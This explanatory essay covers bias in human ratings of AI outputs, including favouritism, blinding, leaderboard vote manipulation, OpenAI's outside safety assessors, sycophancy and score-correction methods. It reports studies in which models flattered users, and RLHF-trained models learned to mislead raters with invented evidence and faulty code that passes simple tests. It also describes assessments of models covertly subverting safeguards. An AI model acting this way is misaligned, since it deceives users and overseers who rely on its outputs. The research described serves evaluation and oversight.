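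If raters of AI outputs behave in the same way, they will underestimate improvements in safety. Suppose an old model produces 50 harmful outputs in 1,000 and a new one produces 10, and each also produces 100 borderline but harmless outputs. Raters reject every harmful output. They also reject 10 of the old model's borderline outputs, but 30 of the new model's, because they seldom see anything worse from it. Rejections fall by a third, from 60 to 40, although harmful outputs have fallen by 80%.

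Rarity could also make raters less careful. Someone who has passed 300 harmless answers in a row may skim the next one. If the share of harmful outputs that raters catch falls from 90% to 50%, they find 45 of the old model's 50 and 5 of the new model's 10. Harm then appears to have fallen by 89%, when it really fell by 80%. The same rater could show both effects, rejecting a rude but harmless joke and overlooking a dangerous drug dose buried in a long answer.

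Levari and colleagues did not study chatbot ratings, so the size of either effect in AI evaluation is uncertain. A wider category can also be justified, since people may reasonably expect more of a model once it has stopped making the worst errors, and a developer may want stricter rules. But the developer should make that change openly in the rubric. If raters make it without noticing, nobody can tell whether 3% this year refers to the same kind of fault as 3% last year.

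## Favouritism towards a model, a result or an agreeable answer

Unlike leniency, favouritism doesn't cancel out when a rater compares two answers, because it raises the score of only one. If an employee gives their company's own model an extra half point, the comparison with a rival's model is off by half a point. Some raters do this deliberately to get the result they want, while others don't notice that a familiar name, a confident tone or a flattering reply has made an answer look better than it is.

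### A rater who wants a particular result

In *Favoritism in Organizations*, the economists Prendergast and Topel (1996) model deliberate favouritism in offices. A supervisor who likes or dislikes a worker sees the worker's performance imperfectly and reports it to the firm, which bases part of the worker's pay on the report. The firm also has some information of its own, and it cuts the supervisor's pay when the report differs from that information.

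In a simplified version, m is the performance the supervisor honestly expects after weighing the evidence, and r is the rating the supervisor gives. Each extra point of rating brings the worker a benefit b, and η (the Greek letter eta) measures how much the supervisor cares about that benefit. The supervisor picks the rating that makes

ηbr − ½(r − m)²

as large as possible. The first term is the supervisor's satisfaction at helping the worker, and the second is the cost of being inaccurate. The best rating is the one at which a further small increase would gain as much as it costs. That happens when ηb equals r − m, so

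r = m + ηb.

The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration carries almost no penalty, and even a supervisor who cares only slightly about the worker will exaggerate slightly. If the supervisor expects a 3.2 and ηb is 0.6, the worker gets a 3.8. Doubling the bonus doubles the exaggeration, and in the full model, doubling the penalty for inaccuracy halves it.

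η can also be negative. Prendergast and Topel assume that supervisors are as likely to dislike a worker as to like one, so the average bias is zero. A firm that looked only at its average rating would find nothing wrong, although some of the wrong people were getting raises. An AI developer's average could look healthy in the same way if some raters mark its model up out of loyalty and others mark it down because they distrust the company.

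In Prendergast and Topel's model, ratings become less accurate as more depends on them. They therefore expect many firms to base pay less on supervisors' opinions and more on measures that supervisors can't distort, such as seniority, even where those are a worse guide to performance. If workers don't mind risk, the best policy is to ignore the supervisor's opinion when setting pay and use it only to decide which job suits the worker. Developers could apply the same principle by collecting ratings before raters know which launch they affect. A firm may tolerate favouritism if supervisors value their power over pay enough, but a developer has little reason to offer raters power over a release.

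The penalty for inaccuracy is meant to discourage favouritism, but it can also produce central tendency. The firm checks the report against its own information, so the supervisor tries to guess what the firm has seen and moves the report towards what everyone already expected. Annotation companies that check raters against each other create the same incentive. A rater who thinks an answer deserves a 1 but expects colleagues to give it a 3 has a reason to give it a 2.

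### How much a bonus moves a score

Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, tested these predictions on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They asked 780 workers to type the text from 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. The workers got 42.5% right on average. Other people acted as supervisors. Each saw one worker's result on a randomly chosen page and the distribution of all workers' results, then estimated that worker's overall percentage correct.

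For some pairs, the rating had no effect on the worker's pay. For others, the worker received a bonus of two cents per rating point. The experimenters paid the bonus, so it cost the supervisor nothing. Some supervisors lost money for inaccurate ratings.

| Supervisor's pay | Average rating, no bonus | Average rating, rating sets the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to accuracy | 43.2 | 51.5 |
| Falls as the rating error grows | 42.6 | 46.7 |

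Without a bonus, the ratings were almost exactly right on average. With a bonus, they rose by 8.3 points, or 9.7 points after Kusterer and Sliwka adjusted for the page each supervisor had seen. Paying for accuracy removed about two-thirds of the increase. The remaining adjusted increase of about three points could have been due to chance.

Even slight concern for the worker could lead a supervisor to inflate a rating. A supervisor paid for accuracy lost 0.04 cents times the square of the error, so a rating ten points too high cost the supervisor four cents and gave the worker an extra 20 cents. In the simplified model, a supervisor who valued a dollar for the worker as much as 12 cents for themselves would add three points.

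Better information did not eliminate favouritism. When the rating set a bonus, supervisors who saw four pages instead of one gave ratings that tracked the worker's performance more closely, but were only about 1.2 points lower on average. More evidence improves m but does not change ηb, so a developer should not expect favouritism to disappear if it shows its raters more outputs or gives them more time.

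This bias is hard to correct because η varies from one supervisor to another. If the bias were constant, a firm that knew about it could subtract 9.7 points from every rating and recover the supervisor's honest view. But if one supervisor adds 2 points and another adds 18, subtracting the average leaves both ratings wrong, and a worker's apparent performance depends on which supervisor rated them. Kusterer and Sliwka found that ratings that set bonuses were less informative as well as more generous.

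They also expected the most considerate supervisors to exaggerate most. To measure consideration, they had supervisors divide money between themselves and another worker. When ratings set bonuses, the more generous supervisors didn't give higher ratings than the others. They spent longer on the task, explained their ratings at greater length and were more accurate on average. So a developer who screens out the raters who seem to care most may not remove the biased ones.

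The experiment measures concern for workers in general, because the supervisors knew nothing about the individuals they rated. *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) comes closer to measuring favouritism towards particular people. It studied a call centre that kept both supervisors' ratings and more objective records of performance. Employees in smaller teams got better ratings for the same recorded performance. There was also some evidence that supervisors were more lenient towards people they had rated before. Supervisors in small teams may have seen something that the objective measures missed, so the difference may not all be bias.

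Consequences may well affect ratings of AI outputs too, since people in the experiment changed their scores for strangers and gained nothing by it. But a chatbot doesn't benefit from a bonus, and anyone who benefits from its high score is more likely to be the rater's employer, a colleague or the rater. Kusterer and Sliwka tested none of these relationships. An employee's loyalty to a product team could be much stronger than sympathy for an anonymous typist, while a contractor may feel no loyalty to the client at all. The 9.7 points are therefore evidence that consequences affect ratings, but a poor estimate of how much they affect ratings of AI.

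Paying for accuracy is also harder when raters judge AI outputs. The experimenters could do it because they could count the correctly typed images, but a rating of a consoling reply can't be checked against such a count. Paying raters to match experts or one another brings back the incentive to guess. Rilke and Sliwka report that the bonus did not affect a language model's ratings of the same workers.

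### Who has a stake in the result

Employees may hold shares that gain value with a successful launch, and they may have friends on the team that built the model. How strongly this tempts them to favour the model depends on how much one rating matters. One rating among 2,000 hardly affects the decision, so an employee gains little by inflating it. In a staff survey with 16 respondents, or when a single tester can block a release, each answer could change the outcome. A developer that relies on a few well-informed insiders therefore gets more knowledge from each rating, but each rater is also more tempted to inflate it.

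Contractors usually have no interest in which model wins, but they want more work. If the client keeps rejecting low scores and accepting high ones, they will learn that the client wants high scores. A business partner with early access to a model, or a customer whom the developer plans to quote in its launch announcement, might worry that a low rating will end the arrangement. Enthusiasts may vote for a company they admire. Others may mark a model down because it might replace them at work or because they believe releasing it would be dangerous.

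A few raters who favour one model can decide a close comparison. Suppose two models are equally good, but 20% of the raters favour the same one and add 1 to its score on the reward scale. They choose it 73% of the time and the other raters choose it 50% of the time, so its overall win rate is 54.6%. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51.5% to 57.7%, so the developer would report a statistically significant win.

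Outside evaluators can have undisclosed ties to the developers whose models they test. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, appeared in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had financially supported the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, an agreement had prevented Epoch from saying so earlier, and OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. Most of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems reportedly did not know about OpenAI's role.

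Epoch had a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and it kept a separate set private for an independent test. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run that test. Readers had been judging the result without knowing about the tie, which they needed to know about even though it didn't show that the score was wrong. The same tie would matter more for a benchmark that relies on human opinion, because mathematical answers leave little room for a marker's sympathies.

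### What a name does to a judgement

The simplest protection is blinding, or hiding from raters who or what produced each output. One of the cleanest tests of how names affect judgement comes from scientific peer review. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin had the same computer science conference papers judged by reviewers who knew the authors' names and by others who did not. Knowing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. If a blinded reviewer had a 50% chance of recommending a top company's paper, knowing the names would raise that chance to 68%.

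A reviewer with only an hour to spare could reasonably take a famous company's name into account, since its earlier papers may have been sound. But if the purpose is to find out whether this paper is good, counting the company's reputation can hide the paper's faults. A developer testing a new model has the same reason to exclude its own reputation.

Experiments with AI outputs have mostly compared the labels "human" and "AI". In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline asked people to judge advertising and campaign texts by human experts, by a language model and by the two together. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the texts that involved AI. Knowing the source narrowed the gap by raising the scores of the human experts' texts, and the AI label did not lower scores. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues found that raters couldn't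 tell human from AI text without labels but strongly preferred text labelled "human", even when the experimenters had swapped the labels.

Swapping labels separates the effect of the name from the effect of the text. A developer could do the same with two models. Suppose its own model wins 58% of comparisons under the correct names and 46% when the names are swapped. The two figures average 52%, so the model's real advantage is about two points over an even split, and its name adds about six. Deceiving raters needs some care, and the developer should tell them afterwards. Showing some raters no names gives a similar answer without deception.

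These experiments don't show how strongly people favour one AI company over another. The labels "human" and "AI" differ more than the names of two chatbots do, and the participants had no job or shares at stake. Having such a stake could make employees more biased, but they could also be less biased if they have learned to be critical of the product.

Blinding also fails when raters recognise a model by its habits. One chatbot may use headings and bullet points for everything, and another may open with praise. Staff who use a model daily will often recognise it from one sentence. The developer can test the blinding by asking raters to guess which model wrote each answer. If they are right 80% of the time in a two-way choice, the test was not really blind. Removing the formatting helps, but it also removes something that users will see and care about.

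Blinding does not help when the developer is rating only one model, because raters know that every output comes from it. An employee who wants the model launched can still give it favourable scores. Mixing in unlabelled answers from older models and competitors' models restores some of the protection.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards are meant to combine blinding with a large number of raters. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor asks a question, reads two anonymous answers and votes before seeing the models' names. Anyone can take part, so the site's operators can't choose the voters or know their interests.

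Researchers have tested how far partisan voting could move such rankings. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025) showed that a voter could identify the model behind an anonymous answer with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes from such a voter were enough to change the ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024) found that if 10% of votes were careless or partisan, a model could move by as many as five places.

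Even a small share of biased votes can affect a ranking. If 10% of the votes between two equal models always go to one of them and the rest split evenly, that model wins 55% of the time. This gives it a lead of about 35 points on the Elo scale, which is used in chess and on chatbot leaderboards. A gap of that size could separate several models that are otherwise level.

Both studies measure how vulnerable leaderboards are to partisan voting, but they don't show how many real votes are partisan. Leaderboards can also add defences, such as limits on repeated voting and checks for unusual patterns. Still, a developer should not let a few points on a public leaderboard decide a release, because the people with the strongest opinions about a model have the most reason to vote.

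### OpenAI's outside assessors

Developers can also bring in outsiders to reduce the influence of their own staff. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organisations. These assessors examine training records, tests and safeguards rather than scoring single answers, and their conclusions could inform the expert and managerial judgements that releases depend on. The announcements, as thezvi quotes and summarises them, describe quite different arrangements.

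| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
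| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

OpenAI says the assessors can see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. It also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

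Critics replied that this was far less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

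Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. It notes that METR had proposed a broader assessment in October, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it also has a stake. The lawsuit doesn't weaken the points about access, because readers can check them against the announcements.

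Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from a report, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess. But OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

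The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving assessors the access it had promised and had interpreted the whole scope of the work as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said assessors had the largest training run so far, its transcripts, the monitoring systems and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the limits on access were. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion.

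In the favouritism model, this dispute is mostly about m, the assessor's honest estimate. An assessor with no interest in the outcome can still be wrong if the developer controls the evidence. Suppose 1% of a training run's transcripts contain an attempt to subvert a safeguard. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the developer withholds a small category of transcripts for security reasons, and 80% of the attempts are in it, a sample of 300 from the rest has only about a 45% chance, even if everybody has acted in good faith.

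Assessors also have interests that could bias their findings. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second, broader assessment in early 2027, and METR's second assessment still depends on agreeing its scope. A harsh report could jeopardise future access. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. None of this is evidence that an assessor has softened a finding, and Meinke's public complaint within weeks of the announcement suggests that Apollo, at least, was willing to annoy its host.

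Employees who talk to assessors may feel the pressure more. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of model designs to an outside safety researcher. The researchers dispute the company's account and say they never received a written explanation. Either way, other staff could reasonably become more cautious about what they tell an outsider.

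Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that stronger terms are possible. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says METR's researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication. It can still ask METR to remove information in a few categories, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three levels of outside assessment, and SecureBio, at the lowest level, needs permission to publish.

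We do not yet know how either arrangement would handle a finding that threatened a major launch. Until we do, a developer should not count an assessor's "we could not determine this" as a pass, because otherwise it could improve its result by giving the assessor less access.

### Answers that agree with the rater

When users rate replies to their own questions, they have a personal interest in the answer. They may have asked whether they were right to shout at a colleague or whether their business plan makes sense. An answer that takes their side is pleasant to read, and may also seem more accurate because they already believed what it says. When it does, the bias enters through m. The rater believes the score is accurate and isn't trading accuracy for a benefit.

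Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in training data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took about 15,000 comparisons from a dataset of human preferences, had a language model describe how the two answers in each pair differed, and tested which differences predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also predicted preference. Because the analysis is statistical, some of the apparent effect of agreement could come from another quality that the descriptions missed.

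In a second, more direct test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and imagined a user who believed each one. They compared answers that persuasively agreed with the user, answers that only stated the correction, and answers that corrected the user and explained why. A preference model, trained to predict human choices, scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above the explained correction nearly half the time. Human raters usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

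The models in that study are now several generations old, but the preference has not gone away. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where members judge who is at fault in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

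Reddit users may be harsher than a friend would be, and they are only one standard of good advice, but the experiments don't depend on their judgments. In three preregistered studies with 2,405 participants, people saw either a sycophantic or a less agreeable AI response to a personal conflict. Some discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After a single interaction, those who got the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more and preferred it.

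The participants called the two versions objective at about the same rate, so they evidently didn't notice the flattery. Asking users on a rating form whether an answer was fair would not have revealed it. The effects also held after the researchers accounted for the response's style and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Hiding the source from users would not have protected them, because the bias came from what the answer said about them.

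A developer that rewards these ratings will get more agreement, and the earlier calculation of how training enlarges a mild preference applies here too. The GPT-4o update was one public example. Outside raters could have checked that update and have no personal stake, but they may still have opinions on the subject. For example, raters who support a tax policy will like a chatbot's defence of it.

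### Confidence and length

Raters with no personal interest in the result can still miss mistakes in a confident answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked crowdworkers to give answers an overall score and to mark ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. A developer that looked only at the overall score could easily prefer a model that invents an answer to one that admits it doesn't know.

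They then instructed models to write more or less assertively and compared the crowdworkers' error reports with more careful checks of their own. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than the checks found. The confident tone appealed to raters and also made them worse at spotting factual errors, a task with a right answer.

Training can increase this effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used rewards based on human approval to train models to answer questions about a long text and to solve programming problems. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct. After training, people found the outputs more convincing, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points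 for the programs.

Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, but they had learned, for example, to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The raters had a time limit, and experts with a day to spend would have caught more of the errors, but most paid raters don't have that long. The increase shows that a miss rate measured before training can greatly underestimate how many errors raters miss afterwards.

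Length also influences raters. They may take a long answer as a sign of effort or knowledge, and few check every sentence. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Does Style Matter?* (2024), estimated how much length and formatting influenced votes on Chatbot Arena. They added these features to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the difference between two answers' lengths could explain part of a win. Length had by far the largest effect of the features they tested. After the adjustment, some models known for long, heavily formatted answers dropped several places in the ranking, and some with plainer answers rose.

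### When a preference is real

A developer might object that subtracting the effect of style from ratings discards a real part of quality and replaces preferences that users are entitled to with the developer's own. Someone in distress may need warmth as much as information, and a clear, confident explanation is more useful than a hesitant one with the same content. A long answer may be better because it covers a case that the short one leaves out.

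The objection is right about some ratings. If two answers contain the same facts and users choose the warmer one, they have made no mistake. It would also be odd to call it an error when people feel less comforted on learning that a message came from a machine, since a recipient may reasonably care whether somebody took the trouble to write. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found this reaction, though the AI's messages had otherwise made people feel more heard than those written by humans.

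Whether a preference is an error depends on the question the rater was answering. "Which reply would you rather receive?" leaves room for warmth. "Which reply contains a factual error?" doesn't, and a warm tone that changes the answer has caused a mistake. Developers can test for this by varying tone and correctness separately. They write four versions of an answer, correct and wrong, each in a plain and a confident style, and show each rater only one. In an invented example, raters accept these shares as accurate:

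| Style | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 30% |
| Confident | 94% | 55% |

The confident style makes raters slightly better at recognising correct answers and much worse at catching wrong ones. If a model is correct 90% of the time, raters will accept 84% of its answers in the plain style and about 90% in the confident one. If the model passes only when raters accept at least 90% of its answers, the developer could turn a failure into a pass by changing the tone. The developer could justify keeping the confident style if it had raised only the score for how pleasant the answers were to read.

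Length is harder to isolate, since a longer answer usually says more. A fair test would compare a version with useful detail added to one with the same number of words of padding. If raters reward both equally, they are responding to length, but if they reward only the detail, penalising long answers would make the model worse. The adjustment for Chatbot Arena can't make this distinction, because it measures the number of words, not what they add.

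To test whether raters favour answers that agree with them, the developer can keep the answer fixed and change the opinion the user expresses beforehand. Suppose an answer correctly says that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. If users who already believed this rate its accuracy at 4.6 and those who believed the opposite rate it at 3.4, their beliefs account for the 1.2-point gap. On a question of values, a similar gap may be a legitimate disagreement, and the developer would have to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

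Some preferences are both sincere and harmful to the person who has them. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the response that left them less willing to repair a relationship, and more information about its accuracy might not have changed their minds. A developer can learn something by asking people to rate the response again a week later, when the conflict has developed further, or by asking whether they would want a friend to get the same advice. If these answers differ from the thumbs-up given at the end of the conversation, the developer has to decide which to believe, and can't do so from the thumbs-up alone.

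## Detecting and correcting rater bias

A developer can reduce rater bias through the design of the rating task, then estimate the remaining bias and adjust the scores. The adjustment depends on the design, because if two raters have never judged the same output, the developer cannot determine from their scores whether one of them is lenient or received better work.

### Rubrics and training

Specific criteria mainly limit leniency and central tendency, because they leave raters less freedom to decide what a 3 means. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested XSTS at Meta. Raters use this scale to score how closely a translation matches the meaning of the original, with examples for each score. For instance, "James voted for Biden" and "Biden voted for James" earn a 2. Raters agreed more closely on a four-point version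 of XSTS than on a general five-point quality scale. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.43 against 0.34 for translations into English, and 0.67 against 0.52 for translations out of English.

The gain was uneven, and for Indonesian into English, kappa fell from 0.50 to 0.12. XSTS also had one fewer category and left out fluency, on which people's judgments differ widely, so some of the improvement probably came from giving raters an easier task. A chatbot developer could raise agreement in the same way by dropping tone from the rubric, but the ratings would no longer cover tone.

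Training narrows the differences between raters without removing them. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) used professional raters trained in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters mark each translation error as major or minor and a formula converts the marks into a score. Each rater had about the same amount of work, with equal numbers of passages from each translation system, so their average scores should have been close. Instead, the averages ranged up to 20% either side of the mean for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues concluded from similar ratings that most such gaps arose because some raters were more severe than others, marking as major the errors that others marked as minor, and not because raters did the job wrongly.

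Instructions may also fail to explain how to use the scale. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined raters who had scored the same English–Japanese translations on a slider from 0 to 100. One rater never gave a score below 52. Another used only 13 different scores, nearly all close to tick marks on the slider. Knowles and Lo point out that using the whole slider and staying near the labelled marks are both reasonable readings of the instructions. They suggest showing raters sample translations with the expected range of scores, but have not tested whether this changes how raters score.

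### Deciding who rates what

Random assignment keeps rater severity from consistently favouring one model, but in a small study one model can still get the harsher raters by chance. A stronger design is to have the same rater rate every model's answer to a prompt, so that any constant severity in that rater affects all the models equally.

Riley and colleagues compared ways of assigning translations to raters, using nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages, each passage rated by three professionals. They simulated many smaller studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings, then checked how often two studies with the same design agreed. They counted two studies as agreeing only if every significant difference between systems in the first pointed the same way in the second. English–German studies agreed about twice as often when one rater judged all the systems' translations of a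 document as when translations were assigned without that rule. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, generally helped less. This balances a rater's overall severity but not, for example, a particular strictness about the style of legal texts.

Knowles and Lo consider the design impractical because a rater who reads many slightly different translations of the same sentence will tire. The raters in Riley and colleagues' data managed it with 13 to 15 systems, but the stability measure can't resolve the disagreement, because fatigue that distorted every study in the same way would produce stable but wrong rankings. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one. Fatigue is a much smaller worry with only two or three chatbots to compare.

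In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters each scored every proposal from teams that had worked with or without AI. Their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but these differences cancelled out in comparisons between teams because every team had the same raters. The absolute scores still depended on who was on the panel. The raters' rankings of the teams also correlated at only 0.35 to 0.55, and having every rater score every proposal does not reduce that kind of disagreement.

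On a fixed budget, having several raters score the same output means that fewer outputs get rated. Riley and colleagues got more stable rankings when raters scored many documents once than when they scored half as many twice. This result applies when the goal is to rank systems and the raters are experts who already know the task. But without any double ratings, the developer can't measure how far the raters differ. A reasonable compromise is to give most outputs to one rater each and a small common set to every rater.

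### Anchor items

Anchor items are a common set, with agreed scores, that every rater scores. Comparing a rater's scores with the agreed ones shows directly whether the rater is lenient or severe, whatever other items the rater has seen. Licht and colleagues needed anchor items because a different group of people rated each language, and Meta wanted to know which translation systems were good enough to use. They chose 1,000 pairs of English sentences of widely varying quality, on which earlier raters had agreed. If the agreed average was 3.0 and a rater averaged 3.2 on the set, they subtracted 0.2 from all that rater's scores.

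The researchers applied one correction to each language, and some of the corrections were large enough to affect a launch. The average for Slovenian into English fell from 4.88 to 4.47, so a system held to a hypothetical threshold of 4.5 would have passed before the correction and failed after it. Portuguese into English rose from fifth place to second, which the researchers expected because Portuguese is close to English and has plenty of training data. Across all the languages, the ratings' correlation with BLEU, an automatic score based on overlap with human translations, rose from 0.80 to 0.85. This is only moderate evidence that the correction worked, because BLEU is a poor measure of quality.

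A constant correction cannot fix central tendency, but anchors at two levels of quality can. Suppose experts agree that one group of anchors deserves a 2 and another a 5, and a rater gives them 2.5 and 4. The rater has halved every distance from the midpoint of 3, and the developer can reverse this with

corrected score = 2 × score − 3.

The formula then corrects a model's score from the rater's 3.75 back to 4.5. It also doubles the random error in every score, so the developer needs more ratings for the same precision. Licht and colleagues tried a two-point correction with human reference translations as the second fixed point, and it matched BLEU slightly less well than the simple shift. References may not be equally good in every language. The combined correction also gave one system an average of 0.90 on a scale that starts at 1, because the formula doesn't keep scores within the scale.

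Most projects cannot afford a set of 1,000 anchors. If a rater's individual scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point, 25 anchors will measure the rater's average severity to within about 0.4 points, and 100 to within about 0.2. Licht and colleagues picked sentences whose scores earlier raters had agreed on. These were probably easier than average, so they may not reveal leniency on hard outputs. If the earlier raters were all too generous, the agreed scores are also too high.

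Testing companies use a similar method when a panel changes. According to the Center for Assessment, the new raters rescore a sample of old responses, and the company adjusts for the difference between the two sets of scores. If last year's panel gave the sample an average of 3.8 and this year's gives it 3.5, the company adds 0.3 to this year's scores. This makes the two years' scores comparable, but both panels could still be wrong.

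### Side-by-side judgement

Showing two outputs together cancels a rater's constant leniency and may also help raters notice errors. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same professional translators judged the same translations in three ways. The table shows how well they agreed about which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

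| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, only choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

All six figures are low, and choosing the better translation hardly improved on rating translations one at a time. But individual raters became much more consistent. When two Chinese–English translations shared an error, raters marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they had seen the translations separately and 67% if they had seen them together. Some of this may be due to practice, because the separate ratings were made in 2023 and the side-by-side ratings in 2024. Consistency also rose from 27% to 47% between translations that raters had never seen side by side.

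Raters called 19% of the Chinese–English pairs equal when they only had to choose between the translations, but gave tied scores to 7% when they marked errors one translation at a time. Song and colleagues deliberately picked systems of similar quality, so many of these ties may be correct. But an "about the same" button restores the middle option, and a rater who avoids commitment can use it as freely as a 3 on a five-point scale.

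### Forced distributions

A forced distribution counters leniency and central tendency by fixing how often raters may use each score. Suppose each rater must give 10% of outputs a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5. Raters then can't give every output a 4 or keep all their scores near the middle.

The rule also fixes the average at exactly 3.0. If raters score one model at a time, an excellent model and a terrible one both get 3.0, so the average is useless for a release threshold. The rule distorts individual scores too. If a rater has 20 answers and only one deserves less than a 4, the quota still requires six scores of 1 or 2, so at least five good answers get a failing mark. A reward model trained on these scores would learn from differences that the rater had to invent.

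The quota does less harm when raters see a mixture of models, because better models can then receive more of the high scores. It works as a coarse ranking of the outputs. But a model's score then depends on its competitors, and adding a weak model to the batch raises the other models' scores even though their outputs haven't improved. The quota also doesn't remove favouritism, since raters still choose which outputs get the limited number of 5s.

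A quota for each score makes sense only when the developer knows the true spread of quality. If a training exercise has equal numbers of anchors worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it would be accurate to tell raters to use every score equally often. When raters score a strong new model, most outputs may deserve a 4 or 5, so raters need to be allowed to give mostly high scores. The developer also needs to plant some bad answers to check that raters would still give low scores.

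### Standardising each rater's scores

The adjustment that WMT's organisers made to translation scores turns each one into a z-score,

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's scores. The method assumes that every rater received outputs of about the same quality.

Suppose two raters are equally accurate, but Rater A mostly receives a new model's answers and Rater B mostly receives an older model's. A's scores average 4.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and B's average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Standardizing each rater's scores turns a 4 from A into −0.67 and a 4 from B into +1.0. Both raters' scores now average zero, and the new model's real advantage of 1.2 points has almost disappeared.

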